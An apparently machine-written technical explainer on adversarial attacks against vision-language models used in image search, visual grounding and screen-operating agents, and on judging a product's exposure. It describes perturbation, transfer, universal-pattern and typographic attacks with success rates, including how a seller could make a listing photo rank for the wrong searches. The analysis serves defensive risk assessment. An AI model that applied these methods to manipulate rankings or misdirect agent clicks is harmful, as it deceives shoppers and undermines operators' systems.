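# Security Risks of Vision-Language Models in Image Search and Visual Grounding Products

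## How image-text matching models work

A vision-language pretrained (VLP) model is a neural network trained on a large collection of images paired with text. Its basic operation is image-text matching, which means scoring how well an image fits a piece of text. Photo libraries and online shops rank pictures by this score. Document assistants use it to fetch pages for a language model to read, and software agents that operate a computer use related models to find the button a user has named.

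Someone who can get an image into an image search or visual grounding system can alter its pixels, often by amounts that people will not notice, so that the model gives the wrong score for how well the image matches a text. How the alteration works depends on how the model calculates that score.

### Two encoders

An encoder turns an input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The two-encoder design has one encoder for images and another for text. Both produce lists of the same length, so a photograph and a sentence can be compared directly.

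*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, the model that made this design standard. The researchers gathered 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained both encoders together. A batch of N pairs has N × N possible image-text combinations, of which N are real pairs and N² − N are wrong ones. Training adjusts the encoders so that real pairs end up close together and wrong pairs far apart, which is why it is called contrastive training. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each training step compared 32,768 real pairs with more than a billion wrong ones.

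The loss, the quantity that training drives down, treats each image as a multiple-choice question whose options are all the texts in the batch. For image i, the model gives text j the probability

p(j | i) = exp(γ s_ij) / Σ_k exp(γ s_ik)

where s_ij is the similarity of the two embeddings and γ is a scale that the model learns. The penalty is −log of the probability on the true text. The same sum then runs the other way, with texts as questions and images as options, and the loss averages the two.

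*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced SigLIP, which learns to judge whether each image-text pair matches, instead of picking the match from a batch as CLIP does. The penalty for each pair is log(1 + exp(−z(γs + b))), where s is the pair's similarity, z is +1 for a real pair and −1 for a wrong one, and γ and b are a learned scale and offset. This method uses less memory and performed clearly better in batches smaller than about 16,000. Adding the same constant to every similarity leaves CLIP's loss unchanged, so CLIP's training only determines how similarities compare with one another. SigLIP's training also determines roughly how high a similarity must be to count as a match, which matters to anyone who sets a cut-off such as "show nothing below 0.25".

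The two-encoder design is still competitive. *Clipstral* (2026) presents a 1.2-billion-parameter model that Mistral AI trained with CLIP's loss on a pool of about 7.6 billion image-text pairs. Its main rivals are chatbot-style vision-language models retrained so that a single network embeds both images and text. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents two of these, built at Alibaba. In Mistral's comparison, Clipstral was the best image retriever among open-weight models of up to 4 billion parameters, though Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter version scored higher. For an attacker, the two kinds of model have much in common, because both produce embeddings and rank results by the same formula.

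### Ranking a gallery

That formula is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator divides by the embeddings' lengths, so that only their directions count. To illustrate with invented two-number embeddings, suppose a shopper types "red bicycle" and the text encoder returns (3, 4). The shop has three pictures.

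| Picture | Embedding | Cosine with (3, 4) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bicycle | (4, 3) | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 | 1 |
| Child's scooter | (2, 0) | 6 / (5 × 2) = 0.60 | 2 |
| Bowl of soup | (8, −6) | 0 / (5 × 10) = 0 | 3 |

The soup has the longest embedding but ranks last. Real embeddings have many more entries: 1,024 for Clipstral, and 2,048 or 4,096 for Alibaba's model, depending on its size.

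The shop's pictures form its gallery, the stored collection that a search system ranks. Running the image encoder over the whole gallery for every search would be far too slow, so the system runs it once per picture, usually when the picture is added, and keeps the resulting embeddings in an index. At search time, it encodes only the query. Once an altered picture is in the index, it can therefore do harm in every later search where the query's embedding is close to its own, without further action by the uploader.

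The bicycle search is text-to-image retrieval. In image-to-text retrieval, the query is an image and the gallery contains texts, such as captions or product descriptions. Many products also let users search for images with an image, using the same calculation.

### Fusion before scoring

Cosine similarity compares an image embedding with a text embedding. The image encoder produces its embedding before any query arrives, so the similarity score cannot reflect image details that the embedding omits. In a fusion design, image and text features interact before the model computes a score.

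*Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced ALBEF, a much-studied image-text matching model built at Salesforce. An image encoder produces an embedding for each patch of the picture and one for the whole picture, and a text encoder does the same for the words and the whole text. A third network, with six layers, then combines the two sets of embeddings by cross-attention. Each layer adds a weighted mix of the patch features to each word's features, with more weight on the patches relevant to that word. A final layer converts the result into a probability that the image and text match. The training data includes mismatched pairs chosen to be difficult, in which the text resembles the true caption but differs in some detail.

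Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *BLIP*, kept the separate encoders and the fused matching score, and added a mode in which the network writes a caption. TCL, another model common in attack experiments, shares ALBEF's layout. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, further distinguish models that put both inputs through one shared network from "dual-stream" models, which have separate encoders with interaction between them. In both kinds, the features mix before the final score. When assessing whether an attack carries over from one model to another, Yu and colleagues treat ALBEF and TCL as a different family from CLIP.

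Fusion takes more computation because it needs a pass for every combination of picture and query, whereas a cosine index needs only one encoder pass per picture. ALBEF therefore uses cosine similarity to pick a shortlist from the whole gallery, then reorders only the shortlist by fused score. Alibaba's release divides the work the same way, with one model for embeddings and a reranker that takes the query and one candidate together. A prompt asks the reranker whether the candidate meets the query, and the score comes from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its next word.

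An attacker can hide a picture just by pushing it off the shortlist, because the fused model scores only the pictures on it. To promote a picture, the attacker has to get it onto the shortlist and then keep it near the top when the fused model reorders the list.

### Measuring retrieval

Researchers measure retrieval with recall at k (R@k), which describes how often relevant items appear among the first k results and is calculated in two ways. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Fnu and colleagues, 2024) uses the share of each query's relevant items that appear in the top k, averaged over queries. Many benchmark tables instead report the share of queries with at least one relevant item in the top k. The two methods give the same result when every query has one right answer. They differ for image-to-text retrieval on COCO, a standard test set of 5,000 photographs with five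 captions each. R@1 cannot exceed 20% there under the first method, because only one of a photograph's five captions can be the top result.

ALBEF's figure there is 77.6%, so it must follow the any-item rule. Its text-to-image R@1 on COCO is 60.7%, and its R@10 is 90.5%. On Flickr30K, whose test set has only 1,000 photographs, text-to-image R@1 is 85.6%. The datasets differ in other ways too, but a larger gallery contains more images that almost match the query, so a shop with ten million pictures should not expect either R@1 figure. Reordering the shortlist helps modestly. On Flickr30K, it raised the average of R@1, R@5 and R@10 for text-to-image search from 90.95% to 93.99% with a shortlist of 128, and a shortlist of 256 did no better.

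In attack papers, a high R@k can mean that the attack succeeded. Zhang and colleagues also compute R@k for the picture the attacker planted, where 100% would mean that the picture appeared in the top k results for every query.

### Finding things in an image

Grounding means finding the region or point in an image that a text refers to. Systems do this in three ways, and the method determines what an attacker has to change.

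A model can locate the object a phrase describes by choosing among regions that a separate detector has proposed. Li and colleagues did this with ALBEF by computing a heat map of the parts of the picture that raised the match with the phrase, then ranking the proposed regions by it. On the validation set of RefCOCO+, a benchmark of phrases that each single out one object, this found the right region 58.5% of the time when the heat map was based on the fused score and 51.6% when it was based on the similarity between the two encoders' outputs.

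A model can also draw a box directly from the phrase. The detector Grounding DINO (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) combines text and image features, picks the 900 image locations that best fit the words, and refines each into a box with a score. When the phrase refers to a single object, the highest-scoring box is the answer.

Agents that operate a screen mostly use a third form, in which the model writes the click position as digits. *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) describes how this works. The model receives a screenshot and an instruction, then generates text one digit at a time, and other software parses the text into coordinates. On a scale from 0 to 1000 in each direction, "450, 720" on a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels means a click 864 pixels from the left and 778 from the top. Some models write a single point, while others write the corners of a box and the click goes to its centre.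 A click counts as correct if it lands inside the intended button. Changes to earlier digits move the click further. If the 4 in "450" becomes a 5, the click moves 192 pixels to the right and probably hits something else, while a change in the last digit moves it about two pixels per step.

### Altered inputs and what the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an adversarial example as an input that is similar to the original but alters the model's prediction to the attacker's choice. For images the alteration is a perturbation δ that the attacker adds to the pixel values x:

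x′ = x + δ, with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The bound ε, called the perturbation budget, is the most an attacker may change any pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so papers write the budget as a fraction of 255. Zhang and colleagues use a budget of 16/255 for images, which lets a value of 120 become anything from 104 to 136.

The budget limits the size of each change but not the number of changes. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the attacker can change each one slightly in whichever direction moves the score as intended. Together, these small changes can move the embedding a long way. In the bicycle shop, suppose such a perturbation moves the scooter's embedding from (2, 0) to (5, 12). Its cosine with the query is now 63/65, or about 0.97, and the scooter outranks the bicycle, even though it still looks like a scooter to the shopper.

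In experiments, a perturbation budget limits how much an attack may change an image, so that people still see in it what the attacker wants them to see. Real attackers don't have to follow this limit. Zhang and colleagues note that someone who only wants to disrupt the search results can ignore it entirely.

Papers report an attack success rate, which is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker reaches a stated goal. Readers need to know the goal to interpret the rate. In Ran and Zhao's experiments, an answer that the software cannot parse into coordinates counts as a success when the goal is to make the click miss, but as a failure when the goal is to make it hit a particular button.

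Attacks also differ in what the attacker can get at:

- In a white-box attack the attacker has full access to the target model's weights and can calculate from them how to change each pixel. NIST's definition includes knowledge of the training data. Zhang and colleagues ask for less: their attacker knows the encoders but needs neither the gallery nor the exact queries. That is a realistic assumption for a product that runs a public model such as CLIP, whose weights anyone can download.
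- In a transfer attack the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, one that he can run freely, and uses the result on a different target without access to it. This works to the extent that the two models respond alike.
- In a query attack the attacker sends many inputs to the target, reads the outputs and refines the image accordingly. Zhang and colleagues allow up to 100,000 queries; for image classifiers, NIST puts the number that recent methods need at typically under 1,000.

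An adaptive attack is designed to beat a specific defence that the attacker knows about. NIST classes adaptive attacks as white-box attacks, but a transfer or query attack can also take a known defence into account. According to NIST, the field has a history of defences that did well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. Tests that don't include adaptive attacks are therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

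Unlike these attacks, which all leave the model unchanged, a backdoor is a fault that an attacker plants during training. In the classic version, the attacker adds pictures with a small patch and a false label to the training data. The trained model behaves normally until it is given a picture with that patch, and then it gives the answer the attacker chose. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the later input, though an attacker who controls the training code can also plant one.

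Zhang and colleagues call a gallery "poisoned" once it contains an attacker's picture. The term can mislead because elsewhere it usually refers to training data, whereas this attack involves no training and does not change the encoder's weights. Deleting the picture and its embedding from the index ends the attack. If the encoder is backdoored, the fault is in its weights, and the next upload that carries the patch will trigger it again, so the operator has to repair or replace the model.

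## How an attack built on one model works on another

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate the gradient of its matching score, which shows how fast the score changes as each pixel value changes. For small changes, the effects add up:

change in score ≈ Σ_i g_i δ_i

Here g_i is the gradient at pixel value i, and δ_i is the change the attacker makes there. To get the most from a perturbation budget ε, the attacker moves every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, so that every term moves the score the same way. The total is then ε times the number of values times their average absolute gradient. Take the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture and assume an average absolute gradient of 0.0001, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 2/255 then moves the score by

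(2/255) × 150,528 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.12

The attack changes no pixel value by more than 2 on the scale from 0 to 255, but it lowers the image's cosine similarity to the query from 0.30 to 0.18, so every image that scored between those two now ranks above it.

Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decided the direction of each change, the score would typically move by about 0.0003, nearly 400 times less than under the attack. The attack therefore depends on knowing the signs of the gradient.

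The sum is accurate only close to the original picture, because the gradient changes as the picture changes. Attackers therefore use projected gradient descent (PGD), in which they take a small step, pull back any pixel value that has gone over the budget, recalculate the gradient, and step again. Most of the attacks below that treat each picture separately take eight or ten steps, each a quarter of the budget in size.

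### Why the change can carry over

A second model has different weights and so a different gradient. How far the same perturbation moves its score depends on how often the two gradients have the same sign. Suppose all gradient values are equally large and the signs match at a fraction p of the pixel values. The second model's score then moves by (2p − 1) × 0.12. At p = 50%, as chance would give, it doesn't move. At 55% it moves by 0.012, a tenth of the effect on the surrogate but nearly forty times the effect of random noise. Even this slight resemblance between the models can be enough to change a close ranking.

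Models respond similarly to some perturbations partly because they have all learned to connect the same kinds of visible things with the same words. But each model also responds to patterns that have little effect on the others, so a perturbation that exploits those patterns transfers poorly to them.

Yu and colleagues tried to separate these two effects. Their surrogate was a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches. They computed perturbations on real photographs, on random noise, and on the average of all the images in a dataset, then added each perturbation to a real photograph. All three kinds fooled the surrogate. On ALBEF and TCL, the perturbations from noise and from the average image weakened more than those from photographs. They remained more effective on a CLIP model with a convolutional image encoder. The cosine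 similarity between the surrogate's and the target's gradients followed the same pattern. Noise has no content to exploit, so a perturbation computed on it mostly reflects the surrogate, which helped mainly against models in the surrogate's own family.

Their attack, DeBias-Attack, uses this finding. At each step it estimates the surrogate-specific part of the gradient from an image with almost no content and subtracts most of it. An attack succeeds if it moves the correct answer out of first place, and the success rates here are for image-to-text and text-to-image retrieval, in that order. With ALBEF as the surrogate and a budget of 8/255, the correction raised success against CLIP ViT from 56.93%/65.85% to 70.06%/73.26%. Against TCL, which shares ALBEF's layout, it slightly lowered success, from 93.26%/93.33% to 91.89%/92.33%. This fits the explanation, because the ALBEF-specific part of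 the gradient should still help against a similar model.

### From Co-Attack to SA-AET

Co-Attack, a white-box attack published in 2022, altered a picture and its caption together so that the two changes would reinforce each other. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of how such attacks transfer between vision-language pre-training (VLP) models, and in it Co-Attack transferred poorly. With image changes limited to 2/255 and one word changed per caption, Co-Attack examples computed on ALBEF succeeded in 77.16%/83.86% of cases on ALBEF itself, but in only 15.21%/29.49% on TCL.

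About half of the failures occurred because Co-Attack moves a picture away from a single caption, but a picture can have many correct captions. The altered picture ended up far from that one caption on the surrogate model but close to another of its captions on the target model, so the match was still correct.

Their own attack, SGA, therefore works with sets, in three stages:

1. It changes one word in each of about five captions, choosing the change that moves the caption furthest from the picture.
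2. It perturbs the picture so that copies at five sizes, from half to one and a half times the original, all move away from all the altered captions.
3. It changes the wording again, this time to move the caption away from the altered picture.

A perturbation that has to work at five image sizes and against five captions is less likely to rely on a quirk of the surrogate model. With SGA, the success rate of attacks transferred from ALBEF to TCL rose to 45.42%/55.25%. The gain was smaller across model families. Against CLIP ViT-B/16, a small version of CLIP, success rose from 23.60%/36.48% with Co-Attack to 33.38%/44.16% with SGA.

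An ordinary attack moves away from the clean picture in small steps along one path, which can produce a perturbation that suits only the surrogate. DRA (2024) and SA-AET (2025) changed the optimisation to also draw on the clean picture and on earlier altered versions from along the way, which makes the perturbation less dependent on a single path.

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, found that SGA's third stage partly reversed the effect of the first two, raising the cosine similarity between the altered examples and the originals from 0.43 to 0.49. Their attack, 2S-GDA, stops after the second stage. It also considers more substitute words and computes the perturbation on copies of the picture with blocks shuffled and rotated.

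### RAO term by term

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks*, combined several of these ideas in an attack called RAO, published in November 2026. For each picture, the perturbation should make the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over random transformations a:

J = − Σ_matched s(a(x′), t) − Σ_matched s(a(x′), t′) + Σ_mismatched s(a(x′), t′)

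Here x′ is the altered picture, t is a caption, t′ is the same caption with one word changed, and s is the cosine similarity of the embeddings.

The first term moves the picture away from its real captions. The second moves it away from the altered versions of those captions, since a target model may receive either. The third moves it towards the altered captions of other pictures. Suppose each term uses one caption, and the picture's similarities to the three captions start at 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10. J is then −0.30 − 0.25 + 0.10 = −0.45. If the attack changes the similarities to 0.15, 0.12 and 0.20, J rises to −0.07, and on the surrogate the picture now matches another picture's altered caption better than either of its own.

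The transformations are random crops, shifts, added noise and resizing. They have the same purpose as SGA's five sizes but are more varied.

RAO also searches more widely for a direction to change the picture in. It stores the gradients from all earlier steps and mixes them with the current one in random proportions to get ten candidate directions. It tries each one and keeps those that leave J higher than it was for the unaltered picture. It then calculates a new gradient at the current picture and at each picture the kept directions lead to, and adds up the resulting steps. Shen and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that perturbations transfer less well when their effect depends on particular pixels acting together. They prove that a simplified version of RAO, which uses the gradients themselves instead of their signs and doesn't enforce the budget, reduces such interactions.

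To attack the text, RAO tries substitute words at every position in the caption instead of only at the most important word. It scores each candidate against the whole image and five crops, then uses the candidate that matches worst.

### The Flickr30K results

Shen and colleagues ran RAO and eight earlier attacks on Flickr30K with a budget of 2/255 and one changed word. The table gives results for five of the nine, with CLIP ViT-B/16 as the surrogate. CLIP ResNet101 has a convolutional image encoder. Each row's average covers its six other figures.

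| Attack | Average | On TCL | On ALBEF | On CLIP ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Attack | 23.29% | 11.17% / 25.55% | 9.91% / 24.16% | 28.59% / 40.34% |
| SGA | 29.40% | 16.42% / 30.74% | 12.41% / 27.69% | 41.00% / 48.13% |
| DRA | 30.15% | 13.81% / 30.69% | 12.72% / 29.42% | 44.32% / 49.91% |
| SA-AET | 31.06% | 15.49% / 30.69% | 14.29% / 30.52% | 44.70% / 50.66% |
| RAO | 56.16% | 33.83% / 53.00% | 32.01% / 49.91% | 83.52% / 84.67% |

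HQA-VLAttack, the strongest earlier attack in the full comparison, averaged 47.84%. RAO clearly improves on this, but its success varies widely by target. An attack built on one version of CLIP usually works on another, but against ALBEF or TCL it fails about two times in three for image-to-text retrieval and about half the time for text-to-image retrieval.

Transfer also works better in one direction than the other. From ALBEF to CLIP ViT-B/16, RAO succeeded in 62.33%/69.88% of cases, 30 and 20 points more than in the reverse direction. Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026) also found asymmetric transfer in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. They suggest that some models may capture the features that others have learned, but not vice versa.

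The results of Lu and colleagues suggest a simpler reason that may explain part of the difference, which is that CLIP is an easier target whichever surrogate the attacker uses. In one test, they changed a single word per caption and left the pictures alone. CLIP ViT-B/16 failed in 29.33%/43.17% of cases when they chose the words with ALBEF, and in 28.34%/39.08% when they chose them with CLIP itself. ALBEF failed in 11.57%/27.46% of cases with words chosen on ALBEF, and in 9.59%/22.64% with words chosen on CLIP. The failure rates depended much more on the target than on the surrogate.

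### When the attacker controls only the picture

All the figures in the table come from attacks that change both the picture and the text. Someone who uploads a picture to a shop or photo library usually cannot edit other people's queries, so for most products the relevant result is the one in which Shen and colleagues removed the text attack. The success rate of RAO attacks built on CLIP ViT-B/16 and used against TCL then fell from 33.83%/53.00% to 13.91%/18.71%. Changing only a word in the text succeeded more often, at 20.13%/40.38%.

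Most of SGA's success also comes from changing the words. From ALBEF to CLIP ViT-B/16, it succeeded in 33.38%/44.16% of cases, only 4 points and 1 point more than word changes alone in Lu and colleagues' test. Headline success rates for attacks that change both picture and text are therefore a poor measure of what an uploader can do.

In the ablation, random cropping and resizing, which any attacker can add in a few lines of code, contributed more to the picture attack than the new search over directions. When Shen and colleagues removed the search, the picture-only rates dropped to 11.59%/16.60%. When they also removed the cropping and resizing, the rates dropped to 5.27%/9.12%.

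Some of the successful attacks that change the text hardly cause errors. In examples from *Transform to Transfer*, which presents another attack of this type, "snowmobile riders" in the snow become "bike riders", a woman's pink dress becomes turquoise, and an igloo becomes an octagon. A search engine that no longer returns the snowmobile picture for a query about bike riders is correct, but the test counts this as a successful attack. Figures for attacks that change only the picture don't have this problem, because the text is still a correct description.

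An attacker can sometimes alter more than the picture. If a shop indexes both the photograph and the product description, a seller who supplies both can alter both, but not the buyer's query.

### What the success rates count

An attack counts as successful here if the right answer is no longer first. The answer may have slipped only to second place, as in one example from Shen and colleagues, and a user who sees ten results would still find it. *Transform to Transfer* also reports success rates under stricter rules, where the right answer must drop out of the first five or ten results, at a budget of 8/255. When SGA was transferred from CLIP ViT to ALBEF, its image-to-text success rate fell from 22.42% under the usual rule to 8.92% for the first five results and 5.60% for the first ten. The paper's own, stronger attack fell less, from 81.02% to 70.34% and 64.00%. The stricter figures are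 more useful to an operator who wants to know whether an attacker can hide a picture.

Tests on small galleries, on the other hand, probably understate how easily an attacker can hide a picture in a catalogue of millions, where many more near matches can outrank it. In the same set of experiments, SGA's image-to-text success rate from ALBEF to CLIP ViT was 36.69% on Flickr30K and 63.72% on COCO, which has five times as many test photographs, though size may not explain the whole gap. These tests don't show how easily an attacker could bring a picture to the top of a large catalogue, because the picture would have to outrank all those near matches. They also don't require any particular wrong result, so they provide little evidence about adversarial hubs, which "Attacks on image and product search" covers.

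The target models are old, with CLIP and ALBEF dating from 2021 and TCL from 2022. RAO's retrieval test includes neither SigLIP nor any of the embedding models released in 2026. Yu and colleagues tested DeBias-Attack on some commercial chat models by asking each to describe altered pictures. They report success rates of 67.46% on GPT-4o and 67.71% on Claude 3.5, both released in 2024. They counted an attack as successful if the description matched less well than the average description of an unaltered picture, a test that some unaltered pictures would also fail.

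Papers also use different budgets. For SGA from ALBEF to TCL, Lu and colleagues report 45.42%/55.25% at 2/255, and Yu and colleagues report 87.42%/88.56% at 8/255. Also at 8/255, Chen and colleagues report about 75% and 79% for 2S-GDA from ALBEF to CLIP ViT, and *Transform to Transfer* reports 92.27%/92.82% for its own attack on the same pair. These figures show that an attacker who accepts slightly more visible noise can transfer an attack between model families, at least when the text changes as well. They don't show that 2S-GDA or the attack in *Transform to Transfer* is better than RAO, which had a quarter of the budget.

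The same altered examples also work to some extent on other tasks. RAO's altered examples lowered the accuracy of an ALBEF model adapted for visual grounding. The section "Attacks on systems that locate objects and buttons" covers attacks on grounding.

### One pattern for many pictures

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each picture. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker computes once and adds to any picture. It tends to be weaker because it isn't tailored to the details of each picture, so researchers often give it a larger budget of 12/255. The attacker can apply it to thousands of uploads with almost no further computation.

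Zhang, Bai and Huang built one such pattern and a universal word that replaces one word in each text. To keep the pattern from fitting the surrogate too closely, their method corrects each step using the previous step's gradient and estimated gradients of future steps. With two future steps estimated, the whole calculation took 553 seconds on a single graphics processor.

With CLIP ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, the pattern and word together succeeded in 52.37%/76.95% of cases on TCL, compared with 24.34%/24.38% for the pattern alone and 35.30%/69.12% for the word alone. Here too, most of the text-to-image success came from the text. The pattern worked better within the CLIP family, succeeding in 36.81%/66.33% of cases on the larger CLIP ViT-L/14.

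In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) left the text alone and increased the number of surrogates. Their largest pool contained 64 public CLIP-type encoders. Using all 64 at every step would be slow, so the algorithm picks 16 each time, favouring those that the current pattern fools least and those that it has rarely used. They tested the finished pattern on nine encoders outside the pool, including a SigLIP model and several encoders much larger than the original CLIP.

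On COCO, the pattern cut R@1 by an average of 71.8% for image-to-text retrieval and 65.8% for text-to-image. The cuts were 42.3% and 34.5% with one surrogate, and 63.7% and 58.8% with a pool of 16. Going from 32 to 64 surrogates increased the cuts by less than two percentage points.

The next table shows results for attacks that change only the image. The last row gives the relative drop in R@1, which is close to a success rate but is reduced by any wrong results that the pattern happens to correct.

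| Picture-only attack | Budget | Surrogate | Target | Image-to-text | Text-to-image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, Lu and colleagues | 2/255 | ALBEF | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 8.96% | 13.21% |
| RAO, Shen and colleagues | 2/255 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | TCL | 13.91% | 18.71% |
| PGD, Yu and colleagues | 8/255 | ALBEF | TCL | 24.47% | 28.36% |
| Universal pattern, Zhang, Bai and Huang | 12/255 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | TCL | 24.34% | 24.38% |
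| Universal pattern, Zhang, Bai and Huang | 12/255 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 36.81% | 66.33% |
| Universal pattern, Huang and colleagues | 12/255 | 64 CLIP-type encoders | Nine others | 71.8% | 65.8% |

The attack in the last row is the most worrying for operators because it needs no access to queries or to the target. But the figures are averages over nine encoders, so they don't show how well the SigLIP model resisted it. Huang and colleagues also added the pattern to every image in the test, whereas in a real gallery only the attacker's pictures would carry it. That probably makes it easier for an attacker to hide a picture, because the other pictures, being unaltered, keep their scores.

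An attack also needs suitable surrogate models to transfer well. Huang and colleagues found that patterns computed on convolutional encoders worked poorly against vision transformers, while patterns computed on transformers carried over to convolutional encoders. Their surrogates also included encoders trained with SigLIP's method, though not the one they tested the attack on. Keeping a model's weights private therefore gives an operator limited protection if anyone can download closely related models.

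Huang and colleagues have published a collection of ready-made patterns for testing. Defenders can use it to check their own systems, but attackers can also use it without having to compute anything. Some of the patterns are targeted, meaning they make a model match any picture more closely to a text the attacker chose in advance.

### Words printed in the picture

The simplest attack that carries over between models is the typographic attack, which researchers first described in 2021. The attacker writes a misleading word on the object or adds it to the image, and needs neither a surrogate model nor a gradient. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a cat with the word "Goose" across it, which CLIP labels as a goose.

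The attack works because CLIP turns printed words into the same kind of embedding as the things they name. Contrastive training rewards this because many pictures on the web contain writing, which their captions often repeat. Liu, Ye and colleagues traced the effect to particular attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which patches of a picture contribute to the final embedding. Some heads respond mainly to objects and others mainly to lettering. When the researchers redirected the lettering heads' attention away from the picture's patches, CLIP recognised the objects again. Accuracy under attack improved by up to 46.9% across five versions of CLIP and four sets of test images, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about 1% at most. This is good evidence that much of the attack's effect depends on those heads.

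This also explains why the attack transfers so well. It relies on the models' ability to read, which comes from the training method they share, whereas a pixel perturbation depends on details of the weights that differ from model to model. *SCAM* (2025) provides the largest set of real photographs for measuring the effect. Nine people wrote misleading words by hand, placed them next to objects and photographed the scenes with their own phones. Each scene also has a matching photograph without the word and a version with the word added digitally. Across 99 vision-language models, accuracy fell by an average of 26%, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of the same attack on household robots.

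Models that use a CLIP encoder to process images inherit its vulnerability to misleading text in pictures. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) corrected only the vision encoders of several large vision-language models, and the models then answered questions about pictures containing such text much more accurately.

*Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) considers an attacker with many pictures, who would be noticed if he printed the same word on all of them. He can vary the words, and the attack still works well if he picks, for each picture, a word that CLIP already rates as fairly similar to it. Words chosen this way also worked on InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images. An attacker can therefore use a surrogate here too, but only to choose the words.

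Against a search product, a printed word is more useful to an attacker than the perturbations that Shen and colleagues tested, because the attacker can choose what the picture will match. A seller might print "bicycle" across a photograph of a scooter to make it appear in searches for bicycles. The robustness tests above measure classification and question answering, so they don't show how high such a picture would rank in a gallery of millions. But CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of label texts, and search results are ranked by the same calculation. The printed word should therefore raise the scooter's score for "bicycle" in search much as it does in classification.

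People can see the word, which is a drawback for the attacker. In an online shop this may not matter much, because product photographs are full of legitimate writing on packaging, labels and signs, so an operator can't reject every picture that contains text. A search engine that ignored printed text would also be worse at finding a particular brand of cereal.

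## Judging whether a product is exposed

An attack that succeeds on a test set may be harmless to a particular product, or impossible to carry out there. Three questions help to judge how exposed a product is:

1. Who can put images in front of the model?
2. How close is its encoder to one that an attacker can download?
3. What happens automatically on the strength of a match?

Some of these answers matter more than others. If attackers can't get an image to the model, none of the attacks in the last section can reach it, even if its encoder is public. An unusual encoder makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them, and it does little against attacks that use printed words, because those don't require a surrogate model. The actions the product takes automatically determine how much harm a successful attack does.

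### Who can put images in front of the model

An image can reach the model as part of the gallery, as a query, or as part of the scene it processes, such as a web page on an agent's screen or a room in front of a robot's camera. An attacker targeting a search product usually gains the most by altering a gallery picture, because it can affect many people's searches. An altered query affects only the person who sends it, so the attacker has to get other people to search with his picture, for example by posting it where they will want to know its origin.

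Marketplaces make it easy to add images to the gallery. On Mercari, a Japanese marketplace with over 20 million monthly users, most sellers are private individuals. *Zero-Shot Retrieval for Scalable Visual Search in a Two-Sided Marketplace* (Rusli, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mercari's image search indexes new listings automatically on upload, so buyers can find the pictures almost immediately. Fast indexing helps honest sellers, but on any marketplace it also lets an attacker list an altered picture, search for it and soon see whether the alteration worked.

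A retailer that chooses its suppliers is harder to attack, because the attacker must first become a supplier or break into a supplier's account. Its gallery can still be too large for staff to review. *From Pixels to Purchase* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wayfair, a home goods retailer, has indexed over 200 million images and adds new products within hours.

Inspecting each picture by eye wouldn't help much. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked ten volunteers who knew about such attacks to judge altered pictures. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the volunteers rated nearly all the pictures as normal and saw no trace of the perturbation in 64.5% of them.

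Operators can easily miss indirect routes. A company's document assistant may index attachments from outside emails, and a photo app may save pictures from group chats. One way to find these routes is to list everyone who can get a new embedding into the index without an employee's approval.

### How close the encoder is to a public one

Some products run a public encoder unchanged. Mercari's image search uses a multilingual SigLIP model that anyone can download. In a one-week trial, users who got SigLIP made 40.9% more purchases through image search than users who got Mercari's previous model, which the company had trained on its own listings. Companies therefore have a good commercial reason to use public encoders.

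Mercari compresses the embeddings from 768 numbers to 128 by keeping only the directions in which they vary most. This saves memory but adds little secrecy. This kind of projection can't move two embeddings further apart, so a picture whose full embedding is very close to the attacker's target will usually stay close after compression.

Private products often use public encoders too. The photo service Ente runs Apple's MobileCLIP on the user's device, according to Ente's *Machine Learning* page. Immich, a self-hosted photo library, searches with CLIP models, and its developers distribute a copy of OpenAI's original CLIP for this. Frigate, which records and searches security camera footage, downloads CLIP models made by the company Jina, according to Frigate's *Semantic Search* page.

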